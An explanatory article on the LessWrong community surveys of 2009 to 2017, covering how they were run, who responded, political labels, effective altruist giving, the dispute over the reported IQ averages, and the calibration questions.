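# The LessWrong community surveys, 2009 to 2017

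## How were the surveys run, and whom did they reach?

LessWrong is a web forum about human reasoning and, often, artificial intelligence. It opened in 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly that became the forum's founding texts. In spring 2009 Scott Alexander, who posted on LessWrong as Yvain and later started the blog Slate Star Codex, asked its readers to fill in a questionnaire about who they were and what they believed. He ran five such surveys. The user ingres, whose posts now appear under the name namespace, was the main organiser of two more.

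| Survey | Organiser | Opened | Days open | Results posted | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | April–May 2009 | not stated | 12 May 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1 November 2011 | 33 | 5 December 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 3 November 2012 | 23 | 7 December 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 22 November 2013 | not stated | 19 January 2014 | 1,636 |
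| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 26 October 2014 | not stated | 5 January 2015 | 1,503 |
| 2016 | ingres | 24 March 2016 | 39 | 14 May 2016 | 3,083, including partial responses |
| 2017 | ingres | 13 September 2017 | about 22 | none | about 300 completed |

Most of the dates come from *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts. A later organiser, Screwtape, collected the turnout figures in *2022 Survey Results* (2023). Nobody ran a survey in 2010 or 2015. Alexander explained in *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* that he revived the survey after seeing a comment that cited "the most recent survey" and realising that survey dated from May 2009. He later put the growth in turnout between his first two surveys at 650%, but the second drew 6.6 times as many people as the first, which is growth of 557%.

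### Procedure

Before most of the surveys, the organiser posted a call for questions and let readers criticise it. The 2012 call drew 481 comments. Readers asked for a pure mathematics option under profession, racial categories that made sense to Europeans, more political labels and a decent online IQ test. Alexander refused "tick all that apply" questions because he could not get SPSS, his statistics program, to separate the answers. He was also reluctant to reword questions he had asked before, since that would spoil the comparison with earlier years. But in the same thread he said he would probably rewrite the moral philosophy question to match the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, though he knew that comparison would be lost.

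Alexander put the questions on Google Forms and asked people to answer in the form easiest for a computer to sort ("English", not "I speak English"). The core questions were followed by extra-credit sections, which he told people not to be intimidated by and which many respondents skipped. Of the 1,195 people who took part in 2012, 453 reported scores on a personality test, 378 took the IQ test he had linked and 367 completed an autism questionnaire. Averages from these sections therefore describe roughly a third of the sample, who were plausibly more patient than the rest. The 2014 questionnaire had a companion version for readers of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey* (2014), whose last part required a ruler and a photocopier or scanner to measure finger lengths. When the organisers of the 2016 survey reviewed which questions people had skipped, the finger measurements ranked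 second, behind a request for a link to one's favourite LessWrong post.

The reward for finishing was karma, the score that users earn from one another's votes. Alexander promised in 2011 to upvote anyone who commented that they had taken the survey, and by 2017 ingres was calling this an "ancient tradition". The reward seems to have motivated people who otherwise never posted, several of whom opened an account in 2011 just to say they had finished.

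The organizers then cleaned the responses. In 2009 Alexander rounded free-text answers to the nearest category by hand, and gave up on a few respondents who had sent political manifestos. In 2011 he dropped one person's claim to spend 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, since a day has 1,440. Another respondent gave their age as 1. The form asked for probabilities as percentages, but some people wrote decimals, so an entry of .01 could mean 1% or a hundredth of 1%. Alexander admitted in *2011 Survey Results* (2011) that he could not tell which, and that Excel was rounding everything to two decimal places. For the 2016 survey, ingres added fake entries to the lists of communities, blogs and stories to identify people who ticked every box, and published versions of the tables with 13 responses filtered out.

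Each round up to 2016 ended with a results post and a file of raw data, so readers could check the work, and they found mistakes. In 2016 a reader noticed that one table listed an average age of 2.4 for a cluster of respondents, and that another showed nobody willing to improve a child's genes, although the same people had approved of such changes elsewhere in the form. ingres also corrected a first draft that had calculated the share of women by dividing the number of women by the number of men.

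### Privacy

The questionnaires asked about income, sexuality, drug use and mental illness, so releasing the data put respondents' privacy at risk. In 2009 Alexander removed the responses of twelve people who wanted to stay private, deleted karma scores on request, and re-sorted the rows so that nobody could match the first row to the first person who had commented "I took it". A commenter then pointed out that he had left in the timestamps, which could be used to restore the original order. In 2011 he removed the responses of 160 people at their request, about one in seven, and sorted the rest by age.

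Karma scores could also identify respondents. LessWrong displayed users' scores, and the ten highest in the 2011 file ran from 7,500 to 48,000, with wide gaps between them. Before the 2012 survey, a commenter warned that a score alone was enough to identify many people, and named a user whose answers were easy to find. Others objected that the commenter could have warned Alexander in a private message without exposing anyone. A defender replied that organisers tend to ignore a leak until somebody demonstrates it. The commenter apologised and deleted the name. Another reader worked out karma bands that would each have contained at least 27 of the 2011 respondents.

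A more elegant proposal was meant to protect respondents who might have been using modafinil, a prescription stimulant, illegally. Each person would toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails. If a fraction *p* of people use the drug, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/2 + *p*/2. The analyst can estimate *p* from the total, but can't tell from a "yes" whether that person uses the drug. Alexander kept the direct question instead.

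ingres worried more about the company hosting the form than about the readers of the file, and moved the survey off Google's servers to LimeSurvey, a program that organisers can run themselves. The call for responses, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey*, made release of one's answers opt-in and promised to scramble the rows and strip out dates and IP addresses. ingres and Alexander also agreed to license the questions for reuse.

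### Who was missing

Alexander called his questionnaires a "Census/Survey", but anyone who saw the link could answer. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

Alexander wrote in 2012 that he didn't know how many people used LessWrong. Of that year's respondents, 34% had no account and another 12% had one but had never posted, so nearly half were lurkers and only about 600 had ever commented. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each, which meant that some 800 fairly active accounts belonged to people who had left the site or ignored the survey. The 2011 survey gave even less information about this, because Alexander forgot to ask whether people had an account. He could show only that 519 of the 1,090 respondents had some karma.

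The 2012 survey also missed people at the centre of the community. Alexander knew several whose lives more or less revolved around the community and who had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it in person. One spent her time on the #lesswrong chat channel, and another only went to meetups. Keeping the survey open longer would not have fixed this, since responses had slowed to about five a day by the last week.

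Turnover was high as well. In 2012, 559 people said they had not taken an earlier survey and 458 said they had. From these and other answers, Alexander estimated that his sample included 500 people who had taken the 2011 survey, 400 who had been around in 2011 but had not taken it, and 300 newcomers. On that estimate, more than half of the 2011 respondents did not return. About 75% of respondents who had written for the site's main section had taken the previous survey, compared with about 25% of lurkers. A change in the average answer from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in who responded, even if nobody changed their mind.

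Most of the average probabilities in 2011 were within a point or two of those from 2009, although the sample was more than six times as large. Alexander took this as a sign that he was measuring the prevailing opinion and not the quirks of one random group. The agreement is good evidence against chance error but much weaker evidence against bias, because the same sort of person may have volunteered both times.

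### The 2016 Diaspora Survey

By 2016 much of LessWrong's conversation had moved to blogs, chat channels and social media, which people had begun to call the diaspora. That year's survey began as market research that ingres was doing for a planned website, FortForecast. A friend who was working on a successor to LessWrong suggested running the overdue community survey at the same time, which is why so many of the questions were about what had gone wrong with the forum and what people would want in its place.

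ingres named it the LessWrong Diaspora Survey, and the name did a lot of the recruiting. Alexander, the blogger Ozy Frantz and others linked to it, and venues that ingres had never contacted passed it on. It drew 3,083 respondents, twice the 2014 figure. ingres read this as support for the idea that the community had migrated rather than shrunk.

The headline number overstates the growth, however, because it includes people who started the form but didn't finish it. Only 2,414 people gave their sex as male or female in 2016, and about 1,577 answered the question on the likeliest global catastrophe. In 2014 the same questions drew 1,490 and about 1,386 answers. Growth was thus 62% on the question near the start of the form and 14% on the later one. The timing data in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) also suggest a lower count. ingres reported a total of 2,850 hours and a mean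 of 102 minutes per person, which implies 1,674 people. That is consistent with the "over 1600" completed responses ingres mentioned a year later. The organisers had told people to allow 25 minutes, but the median respondent took 40, including any time spent away from the form.

The 2016 survey reached many more people than the 2014 survey, but only slightly more finished it. People who had never registered an account made up 54% of respondents, up 19 percentage points from 2014. The share of women also rose, and the share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences fell by five points. Comparisons between 2014 and 2016 are therefore the riskiest in the series.

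The question about where people were now active shows how far they had scattered. These are some of the counts:

| Community | Active members among respondents | Share of the 1,950 who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 13% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private "rationalist" groups | 192 | 10% |
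| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| #lesswrong chat channel | 76 | 4% |

ingres published lower percentages (27% for Slate Star Codex, 11% for LessWrong) by dividing by all respondents, including more than 1,100 who had skipped the question. The ranking is the same either way. Alexander's blog had more than twice as many active readers in the sample as the forum it had grown up beside, and 85% of those asked had not commented on LessWrong once in the past year.

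When asked whether they would consider rejoining LessWrong, 668 people said they had never left, nearly twice the number who called themselves active there. ingres suspected that the 668 meant the community, not the website. Counting people active at meetups as well brings the total to 493, which still leaves about a quarter of the 668 unexplained. Of the others who answered, 557 would rejoin, 205 would do so on conditions and 216 would not. The conditions were mostly about having content worth reading.

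ingres also invited respondents to write in what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak, and sorted the replies by hand. On the intellectual side the commonest complaints were narrow scholarship (20 mentions), arrogance (16), too much theory (14) and a lack of rigour (14). On the social side people called the site unwelcoming (12), too theoretical (12) and prone to groupthink (11). Complaints about the site as it stood in 2016 were much the same, with many more remarks that it was dead. These are tiny numbers for a survey of this size, and ingres had forgotten to ask what was good about the place, so they work better as a list of grievances than as a measure of discontent. A reader who went through the data found no typical complainer. The various complaints hardly went together, and people who had both read and commented on the site had more of them, on average, than everyone else.

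The multiple-choice questions about a successor site are more reliable, since each drew more than a thousand answers. Asked what a new site should have more of, 78% chose data and the testing of ideas, 71% attention to outside sources, and 54% a focus on action in the real world. On AI, 56% wanted the same amount, 31% wanted less, and 13% wanted more, so ingres overstated the result in concluding that people wanted less. ingres doubted that a list of improvements would save the forum in any case, and argued that reviving a site that had declined so far amounts to founding it again.

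### The 2017 survey

By 2017 a small team was trying to rebuild the forum on new software, a project called LessWrong 2.0. ingres announced that year's survey on 13 September in *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017), which made the community's response to the project the year's main theme. ingres planned to keep the form open until 15 October, but about ten days before that date a reader who wanted to share the link found that the survey had expired.

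ingres explained on 8 October in a post-mortem, *HOWTO* (2017), whose full title goes on to promise instructions for ruining the survey and shaming one's family. About 300 people had completed the form. The proper comparison is with the 1,600 or so who completed it in 2016, not with the 3,083, and it still means a fall of about four-fifths.

ingres blamed the name first. With the survey now about LessWrong's recovery, the word "Diaspora" had gone from the title, and people who had read the Sequences and were sitting in a Slate Star Codex chatroom said they had assumed it was not for them. Publicity was poor as well. Alexander did not link to it, nor did the many smaller blogs that had helped in 2016, and the announcement never reached the main section of LessWrong itself. Then there was the software. LimeSurvey was slow and buggy, the volunteer who had nursed the server through 2016 was busy,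 and so was ingres. The end came when most visitors began to see a message that their responses could not be saved. It was false, but it told people there was no point in starting, and ingres pulled the plug.

In ingres's interviews with people who had not taken part, the most common complaint was that the survey was too long. It had about 150 questions, all on a single page, which made its length obvious. Length can't fully explain the drop in responses, though, because the 2016 survey was also long and more than 1,600 people finished it. The loss of the diaspora audience probably mattered more, since many people in LessWrong's orbit were still willing to take a survey if someone they read asked them to. Alexander had asked his own readers to take a separate survey in January 2017, and Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reports that 5,500 of them responded.

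The relaunch that gave the survey its theme also hindered it. A member of the LessWrong 2.0 team, replying to *HOWTO*, admitted being too busy to promote the survey at all. The team member had to post the reply on both the old site and the new one, with a note asking where people should comment in the meantime. The same person had used the earlier surveys to make decisions for community organisations and had found most of the data very hard to interpret. The surveys did not distinguish someone who had once heard of the philosopher Peter Singer in the news from someone whose friends were all effective altruists, so the data were not enough to decide where to hold a conference or estimate how much money a fellowship might raise.

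ingres saw three ways forward: analyse the 300 responses, retype the whole questionnaire into Google Forms, or repair LimeSurvey and try again on another server. Several readers advised stopping there and analysing what had come in. One remarked that 300 beats zero.

The 2017 survey seems to have produced neither a results post nor a data file. LessWrong's index has that year's call for questions, survey and post-mortem, but no results, and Screwtape's list in *2022 Survey Results* still gives the turnout as "About 300". Every comparison of opinion over time therefore lacks the 2017 answers, and the usable series ends in 2016. The surveys also stopped being annual. In 2022 a reader asked on the forum *What happened to the annual LW demographic surveys*, and could point to only one later survey, run by Bob Jacobs in 2020 with 61 respondents.

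## Who answered, and what were their politics?

In every survey most respondents were white, male, atheist and under 30, and about four in ten worked or studied in computing.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Women | 3.0% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| White, not Hispanic | 93.7% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
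| Computing | – | 37.5% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| Students | – | 43.1% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 36.8% | see below |
| Atheists | 84.8% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 80.1% | – |
| Theists | 4.9% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% | – |

A dash means the organiser's write-up gives no figure. The 2009 and 2016 percentages are shares of those who answered the question, and the rest are shares of all respondents. Few people skipped these questions between 2011 and 2014, so the two measures differ by less than two points in those years. "Computing" combines programmers, academic computer scientists and people working on AI. "Theists" excludes deists and pantheists.

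Respondents' mean age rose by less than a year between 2009 and 2016, so younger readers must have kept arriving while older ones left or stopped answering.

Only five women answered in 2009. Women's share of respondents nearly tripled by 2011, grew more slowly until 2014 and jumped again in 2016, when the survey recruited well beyond the site. ingres checked the effect of this wider recruitment in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* by counting only people active on LessWrong or at its meetups, and found 66 women among 491, or 13.4%. The share among everyone else was 17.0%. The margin of error for the group of 491 is about three points either way, so the data can't show whether the share of women on the site itself rose after 2014.

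Most of the atheists had not grown up as atheists. In 2014, 62% of respondents came from theist families, though many called the family's belief lukewarm. One reader of that year's results was more surprised that Asians made up about 5% of the American respondents, compared with about 15% of students at Ivy League universities. Another reader guessed, though nobody tested the idea, that LessWrong had inherited its audience from atheist and sceptic blogs, and that these appeal most to people with an organised religion to rebel against.

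### Political labels

The main political question offered five labels, each with a short description. These are the shares among people who chose one of them:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 44.9% | 33.4% | 31.1% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 35.7% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| Socialist ("Social Democratic" in 2014) | 12.3% | 27.5% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 40.2% |
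| Conservative | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Communist | 0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| People classified | 138 | 1,053 | 1,155 | 1,594 | 1,456 |

Alexander's figures show the share of libertarians falling from 45% in 2009 to 25.2% in 2014. The 2009 figure excludes 28 people whose answers he could not classify, while the 2014 figure is a share of everyone who took the survey. Using the same base for both years changes the size of the drop by only about one percentage point.

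More than half of that fall came between the first two surveys, when the sample grew more than sixfold. The number of libertarians rose from 62 to 352, but the number of socialists rose faster, from 17 to 290. A reader who commented on *2011 Survey Results* found that people with strong ties to LessWrong were more often libertarian, almost entirely because they had been around longer. Karma and reading the Sequences made no significant difference. The reader's explanation was that Overcoming Bias's fairly libertarian audience moved with it to the new forum, and that later arrivals probably included more people from outside the United States. New arrivals explain the fall better than the forum's influence on its members does, because if the forum had been changing people's politics, one would expect karma and reading the Sequences to predict those politics too.

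The big change of 2014 has a different cause. Alexander renamed "Socialist" as "Social Democratic" but kept the description, which in earlier surveys had given the Scandinavian countries as the example. Liberals fell from 35.5% to 27.7% of all respondents, while the renamed category rose from 30.7% to 38.9%. Their combined share barely changed, from 66.2% to 66.6%. Alexander concluded in *2014 Survey Results* (2015) that liberals making up about eight percentage points of respondents had moved to a label they found easier to accept. The surveys did not follow individuals, so this is a net figure, but it is hard to find another explanation for two changes that nearly cancel out. Most respondents who switched presumably had the same opinions as before.

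Conservatives never reached 5%. The surveys also offered a longer list of labels, on which neoreactionaries outnumbered conservatives. Neoreactionaries are a more unusual group on the right who reject democracy and would prefer something closer to monarchy or rule by a chief executive. In 2013, 40 people (2.4%) chose "Reactionary" and 16 chose "Conservative". In 2014, 29 (1.9%) chose "Neoreactionary" and 23 chose "Conservative". The wording of the labels again affected the count. The 2012 form had two alternative lists. On one, 30 people chose "Reactionary", and on the other, 19 chose "Moldbuggian", named after the neoreactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug.

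Few respondents belonged to a party that matched their political label. In 2014, 379 people called themselves libertarians and 26 had registered with the Libertarian Party. A reader of the 2013 results wondered why two-thirds of respondents were liberals or socialists when only 13.8% belonged to the Democratic Party. Part of the reason is that the 13.8% was a share of all respondents, including non-Americans. Of the 781 people who answered as Americans, 29% were Democrats, 7% were Republicans and 57% had registered with no party.

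The ratings of particular issues give a better idea of what respondents wanted. In 2013 they scored each on a scale from 1 (least favourable) to 5:

- Abortion 4.4
- Immigration 4.1
- Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, 3.8
- Feminism 3.8
- Social justice 3.6
- Minimum wage 3.2
- Taxes 3.1
- "Human biodiversity", the idea that populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, 2.7
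- The "Great Stagnation", the idea that innovation and growth have slowed, 2.3

Libertarians and socialists could agree on the first few items. The averages near 3 for taxes and the minimum wage reflect a split, since answers to both varied more than answers on abortion or immigration. A year later, most of the scores had barely changed, but social justice had dropped to 3.15 and human biodiversity had risen to 2.9. With about 1,300 answers to each question, those changes are too large to be chance, though a different mix of respondents could have produced them.

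Ozy Frantz, who did much of the analysis in both years, found that opinions correlated along the usual partisan lines. In 2013 support for a higher minimum wage correlated with support for higher taxes at 0.65, and feminism with social justice at 0.62. Readers were scolded for this in the write-up, because the community prided itself on avoiding tribal politics. One reader was most disappointed by the correlation of 0.34 between support for higher taxes and belief in man-made global warming, since warming is a question of fact. Another replied that some correlation should be expected, because people who reason well should be right about several things at once. That could explain a correlation between two factual beliefs, but it works less well for views on tax rates, because people can agree on the facts and still want different things.

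### Percentages of whom?

Alexander usually calculated percentages out of everyone who took the survey, and ingres usually out of those who answered the question. The first figure equals the second multiplied by the question's response rate. If a quarter of the sample skips a question and 40% of those who answer say yes, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 40%. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from the next would show a ten-point rise even if nobody's views had changed.

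Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their giving and careers. In the 2014 survey, 422 respondents said they were effective altruists, 758 said they were not, and 323 skipped the question. Alexander reported 28.1%, which is 422 out of all 1,503 respondents, including those who skipped the question. In 2016, 665 of the 1,695 people who answered said yes, and ingres reported 39.2%. ingres noticed that the 2014 percentages did not add up to 100 but took them "at face value" and reported a rise of 11 points.

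| Base | 2014 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported (all respondents, then those who answered) | 28.1% | 39.2% | +11.1 points |
| Those who answered | 35.8% | 39.2% | +3.5 points |
| All respondents | 28.1% | 21.6% | −6.5 points |

The second row is the fair comparison, because many people dropped out of the 2016 survey before reaching the question. A difference of 3.5 points between samples of this size is close to the limit of what chance alone would produce. The wider recruitment probably did not cause it, since the share among people active on LessWrong itself was 38%. The same correction reduces the reported rise in people taking part in the effective altruism community from 5.7 points to 2.2.

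ingres made the opposite mistake with students, dividing 968 of them by all 3,083 respondents, including those who had left the question blank. The result, 31.4%, looked like a drop of more than five points since 2014. About 2,300 people answered the neighbouring question on education, and on that base students made up some 42%. Even this figure is not quite comparable with earlier years, because the 2016 totals imply that people could tick more than one kind of work. But there is no sign of a decline.

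The choice of denominator sometimes changed a ranking. ingres sorted the 156 "Other" answers on gender by hand, counted 90 to 96 as real nonbinary identities, and concluded that nonbinary respondents were less common than transgender men and women. But the nonbinary figure (2.9%) was a share of all respondents, while the transgender figure (3.7%) was a share of those who answered the question. There were 88 transgender men and women, so the nonbinary group was slightly larger.

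According to ingres, the share of people without children rose by 5.4 points between 2014 and 2016, a result ingres found hard to square with the others and was not sure how to investigate. The apparent rise comes from an error in the 2014 write-up, which gives 1,317 childless respondents as 81.6%. The correct figure is 87.6% (1,317 out of 1,503), slightly above the 87.0% reported in 2016.

### What effective altruists gave

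In the 2013 survey, effective altruists reported giving an average of $2,503 to charity over the year, while other respondents reported $523. Among those who also stated their income, effective altruists gave an average of 3.5% of it and the others gave 1%. Alexander found little evidence that effective altruists were more generous in other ways. Blood donors made up 51% of effective altruists and 47% of the others, and 73% of effective altruists cooperated in a small game where selfishness could win them money, compared with 70% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

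The averages depend heavily on a few large donors. In 2014, those who answered gave a mean of $512 to two organisations close to LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning. At least three-quarters of them gave nothing to these organisations. A reader noticed that two figures in the 2013 write-up can't both be right. It reports that 450 of the 1,265 people who disclosed their giving gave nothing, but also that 602 people in a smaller group within those 1,265 gave nothing.

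A critic writing as su3su2u1 had claimed that the median effective altruist in the survey gave $0. Alexander replied that five years earlier he would have supported effective altruism but reported no donations, because he had no salary. *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* tests both claims by pooling the two years, leaving out 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey. The median donation was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for the rest, a small difference but very unlikely to be due to chance. Giving also rose with age and income, as Alexander had predicted. A simple regression that adjusts for both suggests that effective altruists gave three to four times as much as others, though it includes only the 347 people with complete answers.

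That result does not show that the movement made people generous. One 2013 respondent agreed with its ideas but hesitated to claim the label after remembering a year without donations. If others did the same, whether people claimed the label depended partly on whether they already gave. The sample also had hardly any older effective altruists. According to the analysis, the gap could close with age: a 20-year-old who gives $60 instead of $20 has done little extra good if they would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway.

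### The dispute over IQ

Respondents' self-reported IQs averaged 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011, 139 in 2012, and 138 in both 2013 and 2014. On the standard IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, roughly one person in 200 scores 138 or higher. Readers scoffed at the averages from the start, and one compared the 2009 figure to members of a bodybuilding forum lying about how much they can bench press.

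Alexander defended the numbers with two checks. In 2012 he asked for scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, which correlates well with IQ. The 321 people who gave a score out of 1,600 averaged 1,486, equivalent to an IQ of about 144 according to a conversion website. In 2013 he also asked which IQ test people had taken, and selected 101 who had taken a reputable one after the age of 15. Their mean was 139, or 138 without the tests run by Mensa, the high-IQ society. He declared that every challenge to the numbers had failed and that readers should presume them accurate.

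His critics first pointed out that only 32% of the people in the public 2013 data gave an IQ. Bright people may be more likely to have taken a test, often because a school wanted to identify gifted children. The 101 reputable scores can't rule out this bias, since they come from the same third of the sample. Another reader compared the SAT scores of people who had given an IQ with those of people who had not, and found no detectable difference. This comparison weakens the objection, but it covers only people who reported an SAT score.

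The 2012 survey also linked to an online IQ test, which measured IQ directly, and respondents who took it averaged 126. Alexander distrusted the test because its scores did not correlate with SAT scores and many people had complained of odd behaviour, though he added that the group scored well above average even on this test. A reader found that its scores correlated with self-reported IQ at only 0.2 overall, but at 0.45 among people with positive karma.

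The most damaging objection was to the SAT conversion. The test's makers rescaled it in the mid-1990s, so the same score no longer implied the same IQ, but the conversion website used the old scale. A reader redid the conversion for the 2013 mean of about 1,470 and got an IQ just under 130. Alexander answered that respondents aged 36 and over, who had taken the old test, still came out at 140. But there were only 81 of them, about a fifth of those with scores, and their result is weak evidence about the younger majority.

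Alexander eventually gave up the figure of 138. In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he accepted that the website was out of date and had treated the SAT as an IQ test. A better table gave 132. He also used new data from Spencer Greenberg's project Clearer Thinking, which had given 3,700 people a set of cognitive tests. Those who remembered an earlier IQ score reported 131 on average but scored 114, and those who remembered their SAT score did about six points better than the whole sample. Alexander decided that even official IQ tests become unreliable above about 135, and settled on 128 for LessWrong, partly by eye.

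*The average rationalist IQ is about 122* gives a lower estimate. The median SAT score in the 2014 survey was 1,490, which is 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The paper multiplies this by 0.8, the correlation between SAT scores and IQ, to get an IQ of 129. It then subtracts six points because people with high scores are more likely to remember them, which leaves 123. For self-reported IQs, it subtracts 17 points, the gap in the Clearer Thinking data, and gets 121.

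Commenters attacked the multiplication. Shrinking the score makes sense if all one knows about a group is that its SAT scores are high, because some of those scores will partly reflect luck or skills that IQ tests don't measure. If LessWrong attracts people for their general ability, which raises both kinds of score, there is no reason to shrink it, and the same calculation without that step gives 130. The 17-point correction is weaker still. Alexander blamed most of the Clearer Thinking gap on unreliable internet tests, but many LessWrong respondents had named professional ones. Subtracting the same amount from every survey's average also leaves the results agreeing about as well as they did before, so their agreement on 122 is not further evidence for it. A mean between the low 120s and about 130 fits the data better than 138, and the surveys can't narrow it much further.

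## Did respondents know how much they knew?

Every survey from 2009 to 2016 tested how well respondents judged their own knowledge. Respondents answered a factual question and then estimated how likely their answer was to be right, usually meaning within a stated margin. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. They can be well calibrated without being knowledgeable; someone who knows almost no history, gives every guess a 5% chance and is right one time in twenty is perfectly calibrated.

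| Survey | Question and correct answer | Margin | Mean confidence | Share right | Mean guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Year Edison patented the light bulb (1880) | 5 years | 26.8% | 30% | 1879 | 1880 |
| 2011 | Year Newton published the *Principia* (1687) | 15 years | 34.3% | 41.9% | 1687 | 1680 |
| 2012 | Year of Thomas Bayes's birth (1701) | 20 years | 33.6% | about 16% | 1767 | 1780 |
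| 2013 | Population of Europe (739 million) | 10% | not reported | 18.7% | 601 million | 500 million |
| 2014 | Ten general knowledge questions | none | 47.9% | 44.0% | – | – |

For 2012, Alexander published the share of correct answers at each confidence level but no overall success rate. Those shares work out to about 175 of 1,068 people answering correctly. A reader with the username Unnamed calculated the 2014 figures by cleaning the data and averaging over all ten questions.

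### What Alexander concluded

In 2009 respondents were right slightly more often than they expected, but with 166 people, a difference that small could easily be chance. Several gave the exact year with 100% confidence, and Alexander wondered whether they had looked it up.

The 2011 result was more encouraging. In *2011 Survey Results* Alexander sorted people by stated confidence, checked what share of each group was right, and concluded that LessWrong did significantly better than the general population. His comparison group came from his own experiment with 50 different trivia questions, so he advised readers not to rely on the comparison. People who gave themselves more than a 50% chance were very well calibrated. Below 50%, stated confidence had little to do with accuracy. Calibration was also poor at the extremes, where 16.7% of those who put their chance at zero were right and 28.6%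 of those who claimed to be certain were wrong. Only 12.2% of those who said 90% to 99% were wrong.

The first two surveys also asked respondents how likely their IQ was to be above the average respondent's. About half of any group should be above its middle, so the average answer should be near 50%. It was 54% among the 77 people willing to guess in 2009, and 38% in 2011, which Alexander called underconfident.

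A later question asked for the birth year of Bayes, the clergyman behind the theorem that LessWrong treats as the foundation of good reasoning. People who were about 50% sure of their answer were right 17% of the time. Alexander called the results "atrocious". He hoped that casual visitors were to blame, but he found the same pattern among about 210 people who had been around for at least two years and had at least 100 karma. He asked what the community was doing if it had not overcome the one bias that is easy to measure and train away.

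Readers had persuaded Alexander that the result on the Bayes question might have been a fluke, so the 2013 result disappointed him all the more. Respondents who were around 90% sure of their answer about Europe's population were right about half the time. Alexander also looked at the 162 people who had read most or all of the Sequences and had more than 500 karma. He concluded that they were no better at judging how much they knew, though they should have been. The data are too thin to support that conclusion, because he split the 162 people into eleven confidence levels, one of which held only two or three people. They were right more often than respondents as a whole at six levels and less often at five.

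In a second test, respondents to the 2013 survey gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the share of people who would cooperate in the survey's prize game. The true share was 71.6%, and only 346 of 647 ranges (53.5%) included it. The question's format accounts for some of this apparently severe overconfidence. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people seem far more overconfident when asked for ranges than when asked in other ways, because they try to be precise as well as correct. A range from 0% to 100% is sure to be right but uninformative, so people give a narrower, more useful one. The true share was also near the top of the average range, which ran from 28.3% to 72.0%, so a more even split between cooperators and defectors would have fallen inside many more of the ranges.

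The 2014 survey had ten calibration questions, enough to average across subjects, but Alexander mostly judged them one at a time. He found respondents "horrendously underconfident" on the easy questions and just as overconfident on the hard ones. The last question asked for the best-selling computer game, which was *Minecraft*. People who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and people who were certain were right 44% of the time. Alexander gave each person a calibration score and found that it did not correlate with IQ, karma or involvement in the community. He concluded in *2014 Survey Results* that most readers still neglected "the very basics of rationality" and that veterans did no better than newcomers.

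### The wisdom of crowds

In the first two surveys, the median guess for Edison was exactly right and the mean was less than a year out, while the mean guess for Newton was exactly right. Alexander took this as a triumph for the idea that a crowd's average beats most of its members. The accuracy of the Edison mean was partly luck. One respondent who disliked guessing had dated the light bulb to 2172 with 0% confidence, to be certain of getting one of the two answers right, and another had written 1700, which pulled the mean back down.

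The crowd then missed Bayes's birth by 66 years and underestimated Europe's population by 19% going by the mean, or 32% going by the median. Averaging removes errors only when they fall on both sides of the truth, but at least three-quarters of respondents placed Bayes too late, and nearly three-quarters guessed too low for Europe. One reader suggested that part of the error about Bayes came from the date of his famous essay, which was published after his death, when he would have been 62. Anyone who knew roughly when it was published and pictured an author in his thirties would have put his birth about 30 years too late.

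### Why one question is not enough

A mistake that most people share also ruins the calibration test. A commenter on the 2012 results pointed out that such a test samples both people and questions. Alexander had more than a thousand people but only one question. The whole group seems overconfident if that question is harder than it looks, and underconfident if it is easier.

Unnamed illustrated this with a question about a racehorse. Many people can name only one, Secretariat, so they guess that and give it a 30% chance. The group looks badly underconfident if the answer is Secretariat, because nearly all of them are right, and overconfident if it is any other horse. Asking a thousand people instead of ten makes no difference, because they all make the same guess for the same reason.

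The survey's own figures fit this account. Mean confidence was almost the same for Newton (34.3%) and Bayes (33.6%), but the share who were right fell from 42% to 16%. Bayes's birth year was probably the harder question, and people did not realise it. A large part of the community had taken both surveys, so its judgement is unlikely to have become much worse in a year. Across the three questions with both figures, confidence averaged 32% and accuracy 29%. Adding the question on Europe's population would probably widen that gap, but four questions are still very few.

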